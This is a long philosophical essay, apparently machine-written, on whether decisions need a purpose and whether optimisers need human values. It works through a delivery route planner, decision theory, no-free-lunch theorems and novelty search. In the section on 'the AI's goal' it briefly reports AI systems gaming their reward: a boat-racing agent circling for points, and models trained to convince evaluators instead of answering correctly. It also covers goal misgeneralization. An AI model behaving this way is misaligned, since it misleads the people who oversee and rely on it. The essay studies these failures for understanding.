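# Can decisions be made without purpose, and can algorithms optimise without human values?

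## What do "purpose", "objective" and "value" mean when said of a machine?

A purpose is the end for which someone does a thing, or for which a thing exists. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far the word applies beyond human minds. Aristotle held that an acorn has an end of its own, to become an oak, regardless of what people want from it. In the seventeenth century, Bacon and Hobbes preferred to explain nature by mechanism, without ends. The disagreement now extends to computer programs, which choose routes, moves in games and answers to questions. The engineers who write them speak of goals, objectives, rewards and values, words that people first used of themselves. Must a program that selects actions towards a result have a purpose? Must a purpose depend on something mattering to someone? Could people build a system whose objectives are independent of human values?

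A program might plan a delivery van's route from a depot to a dozen addresses and back. Nearly all of its code searches for a route by building one, altering it and keeping the better of the two. One line defines "better". Depending on how that line is written, the program searches for the route that burns the least fuel, takes the least time or has the most left turns. A programmer can change that line without changing the rest of the code.

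Real planners work in much the same way. Google's *Traveling Salesperson Problem*, a tutorial for its OR-Tools software, gives a program that finds a round trip from New York through twelve other American cities, which can be visited in 479,001,600 different orders. The solver makes a first route by repeatedly adding the shortest link to a city not yet visited, and it ends with a tour of 7,293 miles. A single command sets how the solver measures the trip between any two cities. The tutorial uses mileage, but a programmer could use travel time instead by dividing the distance by the vehicle's speed. Smaller changes can also alter the route. Google's *Cost model*, a guide to pricing routes, says that a higher cost per hour pushes the optimiser towards faster routes that may not be the shortest.

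The left-turn setting is invented, and it is perverse where people drive on the right. CNN's *Why UPS Trucks (Almost) Never Turn Left* (2017) describes how UPS saves millions of gallons of fuel a year by avoiding left turns, which usually cross oncoming traffic. The setting is useful here because it separates what a program searches for from anything a delivery firm would want.

### The basic terms

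A decision is the selection of one option from several, by a person, a rule or a program. This is a thin notion, and it requires no deliberation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding text on the EU's AI Act, are a little stricter. They too treat a decision as a choice made by a system, but only where the outcome follows with no human intervention. If a dispatcher reviews the route before the van leaves, the Commission would call the planner's output a recommendation. In the thin sense the planner has made a decision either way. (Whether it would count as an "AI system" in EU law is doubtful. The guidelines list search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, yet they also say that programs built on classical heuristics may fall outside the definition.)

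An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a person or program can rank outcomes and search for the best. In the planner, it is the one line. If *f*(*r*) is the number it gives route *r*, the planner looks for a route *r*\* such that *f*(*r*\*) ≤ *f*(*r*) for every other available route *r*. To maximise something, such as left turns, the programmer puts a minus sign in front of the count. Only the order of the numbers affects which route is chosen, so switching from miles to kilometres changes the scores but leaves the same route in first place.

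A utility function is an objective function that represents an agent's preferences, including those between gambles, so the size of its numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the depot manager must choose between a route that always takes 60 minutes and a route over a swing bridge that takes 40 minutes half the time and 76 the other half. The bridge route has the lower average time, 58 minutes against 60. The steady route has the lower average of squared minutes, 3,600 against 3,688, because squaring penalises long delays more heavily. Both scores rank shorter journeys above longer ones when the times are certain, so nobody could tell from the manager's choices among such journeys which score describes her. The planner's line is an objective function whatever it contains, but it is a utility function only if it represents somebody's preferences, including those between gambles. The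 left-turn line may represent nobody's. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) adds two terms that writers often confuse with these: a reward function, which is a feedback signal that guides learning or optimisation, and an instruction, which communicates a request.

An optimiser, broadly understood, is a process that searches for, or reliably brings about, outcomes that rank high on some objective function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. The cap therefore qualifies at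 most under the broad definition, while the route planner qualifies under both.

Behaviour is goal-directed when the result it tends to bring about explains it well. Someone who watched the van for a month without seeing the code might predict its next turn by supposing that the planner aims at speed. How much such a description reveals about the planner is disputed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be considered an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The worry is easy to see with a brick, which, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, maximises the objective of doing exactly what the brick does. Definitions of purpose based on behaviour, for instance on feedback, have to rule such cases out.

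"Purpose" covers two things. A purpose served is the end for which others use or build a thing, as a fork serves to lift food. A purpose had is an end that belongs to the thing itself. The planner serves the purpose of getting the firm's parcels delivered at a tolerable cost, but whether it also has a purpose of its own is debatable. Published terminology offers little help, because writers draw the line in different places. Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what people or processes optimised a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for. The European Commission distinguishes the "intended purpose" of a product, which concerns its use, from "objectives" that are internal to the system. In its example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions accurately from a set of documents and the intended purpose of helping one department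 with its work. But an objective can be internal in this sense merely because a developer encoded it, so having one doesn't establish whether the system has a purpose of its own. A system's objective can also be entirely different from the purpose it serves. If a programmer runs the left-turn setting to check that the software counts turns correctly, the program searches for left turns, but the purpose it serves is testing.

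An outcome has subjective value when it matters, as good or bad, to the one who pursues or undergoes it. A round that ends two hours late matters to the driver, and a missing parcel matters to the customer. Technical vocabulary can obscure this meaning. In Google's tutorial, the command that returns the tour's length of 7,293 miles is called "ObjectiveValue", where "value" just means a number. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical "reward", a word that more strongly suggests that outcomes matter to the program. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the suggestion in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the field that rewards in a biological system might be analogous to pleasure and pain. This analogy leaves open whether a reward feels like anything to a program.

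Human values are what people care about or hold to be right, including where they disagree. Gabriel distinguishes them from market value, since love, friendship and justice have a worth that prices don't reflect. He also observes that in practice engineers can align a system only with some set of beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs are true. Such beliefs can easily differ, as in the delivery firm example, where the owner may care most about fuel, the driver about getting home, and people on a narrow street about keeping the van away.

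### Three things people call "the AI's goal"

So far a programmer has written the planner's objective by hand, and anyone can read it. Now suppose the firm replaces the program with a neural network trained on thousands of simulated rounds. "The AI's goal" could then mean at least three things. The stated task is what the dispatcher types in the morning, "Get everything out by noon, and keep it cheap." The training objective is the score used to adjust the network during training, such as total minutes per simulated round. The learned aim is whatever result the trained network actually tends to pursue.

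The stated task can differ from what the dispatcher means. Gabriel distinguishes instructions from intentions, and both from preferences, interests and values, because satisfying one can work against another. He cites an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled indefinitely, collecting points, and never finished the race. A planner free to choose individual streets could do something similar on the left-turn setting by sending a vehicle round one block all day.

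There is also a gap between what people want and the training objective, because a learning algorithm needs its objective as an explicit mathematical function and people can rarely state their aims that way. When developers or users give a system an imperfect proxy for what they intend, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the error goal misspecification. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Large general-purpose models also have no single training objective, because developers train them in several stages, each with a different objective, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains.

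The aim a system learns can differ from its training objective even when that objective is exactly what the developers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin", since moving right had always led to the coin in training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often.

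Langosco and colleagues had to infer what the agent had learned to aim for. Its behaviour also fitted the hypothesis that it was heading for the tall wall next to the coin, and they ran further experiments before settling on "move right". A delivery network could fail in the same way. If the quickest simulated route always began on the ring road, the network might learn to head for the ring road, and nobody would notice until roadworks there made another route quicker.

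The stated task, the objective and the learned aim each call for different evidence. The stated task is in the dispatcher's message, and the objective is in the training code. To find the learned aim, an investigator has to observe the network in unfamiliar situations or look inside it. The remark "its goal is to minimise delivery time" could refer to any of the three, and it might describe the training code correctly but not the network.

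### Four claims inside one question

The question whether decisions can do without purpose, and algorithms without human values, contains four claims. "Value-free" has a different meaning under each.

1. Deciding requires a goal. A value-free decision, in this context, is a selection that aims at nothing. A candidate is a planner that sends the van along whichever route comes first in a file.
2. Optimising requires a ranking of outcomes. Here "value" means a score or a place in an order, and a value-free optimiser would have to improve routes with no standard of better and worse.
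3. Having a goal requires that something matters to the one who has it. A value-free system in this sense is one for which no outcome is good or bad, however well it searches.
4. The content of an AI system's goals always comes from human values. A value-free system would pursue ends that nothing people care about had supplied.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. One person might think that optimising requires a ranking, but that a coin toss can decide between two routes without any goal. Another might grant that the planner has a goal, in the sense that it searches for short routes, but deny that anything matters to it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a system could be intelligent to more or less any degree and pursue more or less any final goal. It concerns which goals a system could have and leaves open whether achieving them would matter to the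 system.

Much disagreement comes from treating the four as one. Suppose an engineer at the delivery firm calls the planner value-free, and a drivers' representative disagrees because somebody chose to count minutes and leave out rest breaks. The engineer means that the program has no feelings about the routes, while the representative means that the scoring line contains the firm's priorities, so they haven't contradicted each other. They may also be talking about different objects, since "the algorithm" can refer to the search code alone or to the whole planner, including its scoring line, map and list of customers.

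The meaning of "value" can also shift within a single argument, which is harder to notice. For example, someone might argue that an optimiser must rank outcomes, that this ranking is a valuation, and that every optimiser must therefore have something at stake. "Value" first means a number and then something that matters, and the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise connecting the two. The opposite inference also needs a further premise, because the fact that the planner feels nothing does not show that its objective is neutral between the owner and the driver.

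The fourth claim also depends on what "comes from" means. If it means that the goal has a human origin, the left-turn setting satisfies the claim, because a person typed the line and had some reason to. If it means that the goal expresses something people care about, the same setting looks like a counterexample, since nobody at the firm cares about left turns. Even the human origin is harder to trace in a trained network. In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers chose the reward and the levels, but none of them wrote "move right" into the agent.

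## Can a decision be made without a goal?

A shopper who wants tomato soup takes one of twenty identical tins from a shelf. She has made a decision by the thin definition, since she selected one option from several, but nothing she wants favours that tin over the others. If deciding requires a goal, it is hard to say which goal led her to choose that one.

### Picking a tin of soup

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences over the options determine which one they take. When they have no preference between the options, they can only pick. Leibniz, quoted in Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting*, held that there can be no choice between things that are absolutely indifferent, because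 choice must have some reason. The stock illustration is Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally nourishing piles of hay and, on this reasoning, would starve.

A shopper can choose between equally good tins of soup because a reason to take some tin is enough for her to act. Habit, or which tin she sees first, can then cause her to take a particular one without being a reason for taking it. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, someone offers you a bowl of identical sweets, you may take only one, and you prefer one sweet to none. Without that preference, you would have no reason to take any. Similarly, the shopper's ranking might give 1 to each tin and 0 to going home without soup. This gives her a reason to take a tin, but something other than the ranking has to determine which one.

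So the wider act usually has a purpose, even though the selection within it serves that purpose no better than the alternatives would. But a man on the telephone may fiddle with the blue pen on his desk rather than the black one and want nothing from either. Someone who holds that deciding requires a goal could reply that fiddling isn't deciding, but that makes having a goal part of the definition of "decision", and we would learn nothing about selections from the claim.

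Picking is also more common than the identical tins suggest. Pettigrew, in his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, explains that people can also pick between options that differ, if they don't know the differences or the differences are irrelevant to what they value. Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking is not always trivial. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients may know nothing that favours either patient, but how she breaks the tie still matters. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) separates picking from randomising, deferring and judging, which are other ways to decide when the known reasons don't single out an option. The doctor might well prefer a lottery to picking, because a lottery keeps her prejudices out of the decision.

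The shopper may settle the matter by always taking the left-hand tin. Pettigrew calls this a second-order decision, a decision about how to make other decisions. He cites a footnote in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser use it to argue against the theory of revealed preference, which holds that economists can infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who watched the shopper for a year would conclude that she prefers left-hand tins, but she adopted the habit because she doesn't care which tin she gets.

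### Following somebody else's rule

The left-hand habit is a small rule, and the person or program that applies a rule may not be the one that had a reason for it. Suppose an office processes applications under the instruction "if the form is incomplete, reject it". A program can follow this by checking for empty boxes. A lookup table makes the task even simpler, because it lists an output for each possible input and the program only has to find the matching entry. Neither method compares outcomes, though the manager who wrote the instruction did, perhaps because her staff were spending their afternoons chasing missing postcodes.

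The program serves the manager's purpose without having that purpose itself, which matters when the rule works against the reason for it. If the form has a box for a fax number, an applicant without a fax machine will leave it empty. A clerk who knows why the rule exists can let the form through. The program will reject it, and will keep rejecting such forms until somebody rewrites the instruction.

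Rules of this kind can also determine who receives a life-saving transplant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study that simulated hundreds of ways to distribute donated livers in the United States. One candidate rule ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. People deliberate in advance about how large the penalty should be, and so how to weigh competing aims. When a liver arrives, the rule then produces a single ranking without further deliberation.

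A clerk can have the goal of complying with a rule, and she might resist an instruction to break it. The program's lookup table has that goal only if "goal" means nothing more than yielding the outputs it yields. In that sense every mechanism has a goal, including a brick, which can be said to maximise doing what it does.

A rule may even arise without anyone intending its result. Pettigrew notes that social norms, such as driving on the left, often emerge from the behaviour of many people who were not trying to produce a norm. Early drivers presumably wanted to avoid collisions, and they didn't need to want a national convention to create the one that drivers who keep left now follow.

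### The garbage can model

People in many organisations make decisions without an agreed goal or a rule that stands in for one. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) simulated such organisations on a computer and called them "organized anarchies". Their main example was the university. An organised anarchy has inconsistent and ill-defined preferences, its members don't understand its processes, and the people involved in its decisions keep changing. They wrote that such an organisation "discovers preferences through action more than it acts on the basis of preferences".

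The usual account of choice is that people list the alternatives, work out the consequences, judge these against their objectives and then decide. Cohen and colleagues instead describe decisions in organisations in terms of four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions on which people expect the organisation to decide something, such as an appointment or a budget. They liken each occasion to a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution can come before its problem, as when somebody wants to install a computer and then looks for work it could do.

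Each run of the simulation has twenty time periods, ten choices, ten participants and twenty problems. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. Each problem requires a certain amount of energy, and a choice requires the total for all the problems currently attached to it. In each period, every participant works on the open choice closest to completion among those they are eligible to make. The program assigns each problem to a choice by the same test. When the energy spent on a choice reaches the amount required, the program records a decision.

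If all participants have equal energy, each supplies 0.55 units per period, of which the model counts 0.33 as useful work. Seven participants can then complete a choice in one period if it has one attached problem requiring 2.2 units. A second problem of the same size would raise the requirement to 4.4 units. If the only problem instead moves to another choice, the requirement falls to zero and the organisation decides at once, leaving the problem unsolved. Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by "flight". In a decision by "oversight", participants complete a new choice quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. Only a decision by "resolution" deals with the problems attached to the choice.

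Cohen and colleagues varied the workload, the distribution of energy, and the rules on which people and which problems could reach which choices. They simulated the resulting 81 types of organisation with four orders of arrival each, for 324 simulations in total. On average, the organisations left only 1.0 of their ten choices unmade, but 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved. About 40% of choices resolved any problems. Under a moderate workload, when every problem could attach to every choice, the share was 4%. Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. In organisations with some form of hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, against 54% of the unimportant ones.

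These figures follow from the model's assumptions, which Cohen and colleagues based heavily on seven studies of universities. They don't measure how often a real university decides in this way. A choice in the program has an arrival time and a list of eligible participants but no options, so the program can record that a department made an appointment, but not whom it appointed or why. The simulation does show that an organisation can keep completing decisions when nothing in the process ranks the results. Its members may still have many goals, such as complaining about parking or getting home, even if the organisation as a whole has none.

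### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Economists often start from the opposite case, an agent whose preferences are already in perfect order. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s can look like a proof that any rational decider must have a goal. It concerns gambles. A gamble *L* gives each outcome *C*ᵢ some probability *p*ᵢ, and *L* ≿ *M* means that the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M*. The theorem has four axioms:

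1. Completeness: for any two gambles, *L* ≿ *M* or *M* ≿ *L*. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if *L* ≿ *M* and *M* ≿ *N*, then *L* ≿ *N*.
3. Continuity: if *L* ≿ *M* ≿ *N*, there is some mixture of *L* and *N* that the agent likes exactly as much as *M*.
4. Independence: *L* ≿ *M* exactly when the same holds after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third gamble.

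*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) gives only the first three, but the conclusion also needs the fourth, independence. Without it, an agent could rank gambles consistently but not by their average utility, whatever the utilities were.

It follows that some function *u* assigns every outcome a number such that *L* ≿ *M* exactly when Σ*p*ᵢ*u*(*C*ᵢ) ≥ Σ*q*ᵢ*u*(*C*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ are the probabilities in *M*. In other words, the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

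The depot manager's choice of route shows where the numbers come from. Her bridge route takes either 40 or 76 minutes, and her steady route always takes 60. We set *u*(40 minutes) = 1 and *u*(76 minutes) = 0, then ask her how likely the 40-minute crossing must be for her to be indifferent between the two routes. If she says 52%, then *u*(60 minutes) = 0.52. Someone who minimises the average squared travel time would give roughly this answer, while someone who minimises the average travel time would say 44%.

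The preferences come first, then, and the utilities summarise them. Naudé writes that agents who satisfy the axioms behave "as if" they were maximising expected utility. The manager need not calculate anything or have any single aim in mind. The axioms also don't depend on where her preferences came from or whether lateness bothers her. She may have learned them from her father, or her employer may have paid her to act on them, and a programmer could write the same preferences into a machine. Even total indifference satisfies all four axioms. An agent who cares about nothing gets a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, and it would be odd to call maximising it a goal, since anything she does maximises it.

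The theorem also applies to only one fixed set of preferences at a time. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for decisions that are likely to transform a person's beliefs and utilities, and Pettigrew gives the example of whether to become a parent. Someone might rank a childless life first before having a child and last afterwards. Each ranking may satisfy the axioms, but the axioms don't determine which one she should use to decide.

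### Options that cannot be ranked

The completeness axiom bears most directly on whether deciding requires a goal, because it requires that for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some pairs don't meet this requirement. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs her argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, in which only taste matters. Alice has tried both and finds neither tastier than the other. If they were equally tasty, a small improvement to the pie should make it tastier than the sorbet. Alice likes the pie better with whipped cream, yet she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. So the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty, and none of the usual three relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

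Chang calls the fourth relation parity, and she defines a hard choice as one between options on a par. This differs from picking, because the shopper is indifferent between her tins and would take whichever one the shop made a penny cheaper.

There are two ways to resist the argument. One is to say that Alice does rank the desserts but doesn't know how. Chang replies that Alice is the authority on what tastes better to her, which is plausible, although people can be unsure of their own tastes even while eating. Wang agrees with Chang on this point but acknowledges that a minority of philosophers attribute all such difficulty in choosing to ignorance. The other way is to give up transitivity for indifference. In a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a person may be unable to tell any cup from the next and still notice the difference between the first and the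 hundredth. If Alice's indifference works the same way, adding cream could improve the pie without making her prefer it to the sorbet. This second objection does little to help defenders of the theorem, since it saves one axiom by dropping another.

If Chang is right, no single utility function can represent Alice's preferences. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so whatever number the sorbet gets, the function will rank one option higher or rank them equally. Goodman concludes that people's values don't always fit into the objective function that machine learning needs, because it compresses a problem into one number. His main example is fairness. He argues that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one of them, after which engineers can build it into a system.

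Wang accepts the general worry but finds Goodman's treatment too vague about which AI systems it covers and what harm would follow. His own argument is about agents designed as optimisers. Such an agent might have to choose between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. If it adds up weighted scores for cost and architecture, it will always find a winner or a tie. If it instead keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts, both cities stay on the list whether the traveller is indifferent between them or can't rank them. With either method, the agent can't recognise a hard choice. Wang treats large language models separately, because they can say that a choice is hard.

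People can still decide in such cases. Alice can follow a rule: never take an option when a better one is available, and otherwise take any. *Optimization and Beyond*, a prize-winning philosophy paper, recommends optimising only when a best option is defined. There is no best option between pie and sorbet, but neither is better than the other, so the rule lets Alice take either.

The rule does need an addition when choices come in sequence. Alice might swap her pie with cream for sorbet, and then swap the sorbet for plain pie. Neither swap breaks the rule, but she ends up with a dessert she likes less than the one she started with. To prevent this, she can refuse anything worse than what she has already given up. Or she can follow a fixed order, with sorbet first, pie with cream second and plain pie last. This order respects her one preference and never takes her back to a dessert she has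 given up. An observer would wrongly conclude that she has complete preferences and likes sorbet best, the same mistake as in the left-hand tin example.

Chang and Wang would object that Alice has only picked. On Chang's view, a person facing a hard choice can do better by putting her will behind one option, a commitment that gives her a reason she didn't have before. Wang thinks picking is perfectly appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems out of place in a case he takes from Sartre, in which a student must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Even if these objections show that the rule-follower could decide better, she still makes decisions, and makes them consistently.

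### What survives of the claim

An agent can make a decision without having a goal. The lookup table has none, and the planner that sends the van down the first route in the file can lack one too. Choosing in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense does require something like a goal, because a preference determines which option the person takes, but a partial ranking is enough. Alice's preference for cream settles the choice between two pies, although she has no view on sorbet.

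Most selections also involve someone's purpose, because people seldom set up a rule or walk to a shelf for no reason. That doesn't give the program that applies the rule a purpose of its own. The planner that reads from the file will get the van out of the depot every morning, but if it also finds the shortest route, that is because of luck or whoever put the file in order.

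## Can an algorithm optimise without being given an objective?

Suppose the programmer at the delivery firm changes the planner's scoring line to give every route a zero. The program still runs, but no route scores better than any other. The condition *f*(*r*\*) ≤ *f*(*r*) now holds for any choice of *r*\*, so every route is optimal and the program cannot improve on the first one it finds. Depending on how the code handles ties, the planner either keeps that route or switches between routes until its time runs out.

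This supports the claim that optimising requires a ranking of outcomes. The ranking may contain ties, as long as not every outcome is tied. But a programmer doesn't have to supply it. An algorithm might produce its own ranking as it runs, and a physical process might settle into certain states even though nobody ranked them.

### No free lunch

One might hope for a search method that is simply good, whatever it is looking for. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no such method exists if every possible problem counts equally. The smallest example has two points, *a* and *b*, each worth 0 or 1, where 1 is better. There are four possible objective functions:

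| Function | Value at *a* | Value at *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Both worthless | 0 | 0 |
| Only *b* is worth 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only *a* is worth 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both worth 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program that can look at only one point finds 0.5 on average, whether it looks at *a* or *b*. A program that can look at both finds the same best value in either order.

The general theorem covers any finite set of points and scores. For any two algorithms *A*₁ and *A*₂,

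Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*₂),

where both sums run over all possible functions *f*, and *d* is the list of scores that an algorithm has seen after looking at *m* different points. Because this holds for every possible list, any measure of success based on the list also has the same average for both algorithms. Blind guessing does as well as anything else. So does a hill-descending method, which always moves to the lowest neighbouring point, even when the aim is to find the highest.

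Suppose we know that the function on which only *a* is worth 1 never occurs. Across the remaining three functions, *b* averages 2/3 and *a* averages 1/3, so the program should look at *b* first. Not every such fact helps the program choose. If we instead exclude the function on which both points are worth 0, *a* and *b* still tie, averaging 2/3 each.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging a function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. For example, swapping the values of "only *b* is worth 1" gives "only *a* is worth 1", so some algorithms do better than others on a set that contains one of these functions without the other. Closed sets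 quickly become rare as the number of points grows. If each point is worth either 0 or 1, 7 of the 15 possible sets of functions are closed with two points, 15 of 255 with three, and 31 of 65,535 with four.

Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) reports the objection that the set of all possible functions is enormous and includes many that no real problem would produce. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. Wolpert and Macready accept that practitioners never face all problems with equal probability, but reply that a problem's structure justifies a particular algorithm only if somebody knows that structure and builds the algorithm to use it.

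The delivery planner has such knowledge built in. On a real map, a small change to a good route usually gives another fairly good route. If routes were scored at random, altering a good route slightly would be no more promising than starting afresh. Google's solver also uses the lengths of individual links, whereas the theorem is about methods that use only the score of a whole route.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the designer of a search algorithm specifies, usually implicitly, how likely each problem is and how to measure performance. The two-point example shows why knowledge of the problem can't replace the measure. Once we know that "only *a* is worth 1" never occurs, someone who wants high values should look at *b* first, and someone who wants low values should look at *a* first.

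The theorem assumes a ranking from the start, since every row of the table already gives a score for both points, so it doesn't prove that optimising requires one. It does rule out an all-purpose optimiser that would serve any ranking equally well without knowing anything about the problem.

### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a way to measure how much optimising has taken place in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

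bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post on the same problem, gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well.

The measure can't be calculated until somebody supplies a ranking. Google's round trip from New York has 479,001,600 possible orders. If the shortest tour ties only with its reverse, finding it is worth about 27.8 bits. If the customer wanted the longest tour, the same answer would be worth 0 bits, because every other tour would be at least as good. If every tour scores zero, each one is worth 0 bits.

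It is easy to attribute objectives too freely, so Yudkowsky requires that a supposed preference shorten our description of what happens. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up and achieved it with 30 bits of optimisation. But stating that preference takes as long as reporting the tosses, so it doesn't shorten the description.

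He also argues that a ranking must leave most things out. Suppose a switch decides whether the world is saved, and you force it into the right position without knowing how it was set. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder you remove from the switch has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. This is an improvement only because you care about the switch and not the photon. Someone with maximally disordered preferences, who cared about waste heat as much as anything else, could never make what they would consider an improvement.

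Measuring optimisation in bits requires only a ranking of outcomes, not utilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities, so that a near-miss counts for more when it is almost as good as the best outcome. One attempt gives an agent credit according to how far outcomes lie above the worst one. But adding a catastrophe with zero probability can then make the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the credit is for avoiding something that was never going to happen.

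A commenter on that post raises a different worry, using the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet Yudkowsky's measure gives far more bits to whoever presses the first. This is a fair objection to using bits to measure skill or effort, but we still need a ranking, because without one we couldn't say which button was the impressive one.

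### Rewarding whatever is new

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from those that score well. *Abandoning Objectives*, a 2011 paper by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, describes an alternative way to choose which candidates breed. Their method, novelty search, selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from anything on record. It scores each candidate by its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries.

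Suppose three robots have ended their runs 2, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 10 metres is 1 and 7 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is the average, 4. One that stops at 4 metres scores 1.5. Once the robot at 10 metres is on record, another that stops there scores only 0.5. Distance from the exit does not affect any of these scores.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze, and compared it with an ordinary evolutionary search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a successful robot first had to move away from the goal. The ordinary search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. A search that rewards closeness keeps breeding robots that drive into the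 nearest dead end, while novelty search stops rewarding robots for reaching a dead end once enough others have been there.

In novelty search, novelty becomes the objective function in the sense used here, because the algorithm scores each candidate's novelty and breeds from the highest scorers. This objective is unusual because the scores change as the archive grows. The planner's scoring line picks out a route that stays best however long the program runs, whereas novelty search can only pick out the most unusual robot at the moment. Lehman and Stanley had good reason to say that their method isn't heading for any particular outcome, but it still has to rank the candidates at each step.

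Still, novelty search shows that a system can optimise for something it was not given as an objective. It solved the maze reliably enough to count, on the broad definition, as an optimiser for reaching the exit, although its rule for choosing which robots bred made no reference to the exit.

It succeeded because the walls limited the number of new places to go, and a search that keeps finding new places in a closed maze will eventually find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the space outside, novelty search rarely solved it, since a robot could keep reaching new places by wandering off. They had also defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stopped. If they had instead recorded how many times each robot spun round, the search would presumably have produced robots that spun many different numbers of times.

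### Curiosity and robots that set their own goals

Curiosity-driven learning applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, without giving them the score. Each agent had a second network that predicted what would happen next, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error.

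In many of the games, these agents also scored well, even though they never received the score. The researchers' explanation is that dying sends a player back to the start, which the agent has seen often enough to predict well, while staying alive leads to parts of the game it can't predict yet. Game designers usually put new things ahead of players who make progress, so curiosity tends to raise the score.

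Rewarding agents for prediction error can draw them to things that are unpredictable but useless. Burda and colleagues placed a television in a maze and let the agents change the channel at random. No amount of learning could remove the prediction error, so watching the television kept earning them reward, and this slowed their progress towards the end of the maze. Agents with no objective would have had no reason to prefer the television to a blank wall, but these agents preferred it because it satisfied the objective exactly as their designers had written it.

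More recent work lets robots invent their own tasks. In open-ended learning, a robot explores its surroundings with no assigned task, sets itself goals and practises reaching them. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe three kinds of signal that can drive this learning: how new an observation is, how badly the robot predicted it, and how much the robot has improved at reaching a goal. They say outright that the objective function of such learning is to acquire knowledge and skills. In their formula the best settings for the robot's controller are

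θ\* = arg max E[*R*(*g*)],

where *g* is a goal drawn from all those that a user might set in that environment, *R*(*g*) is how well the robot performs on it, and E is the average over goals.

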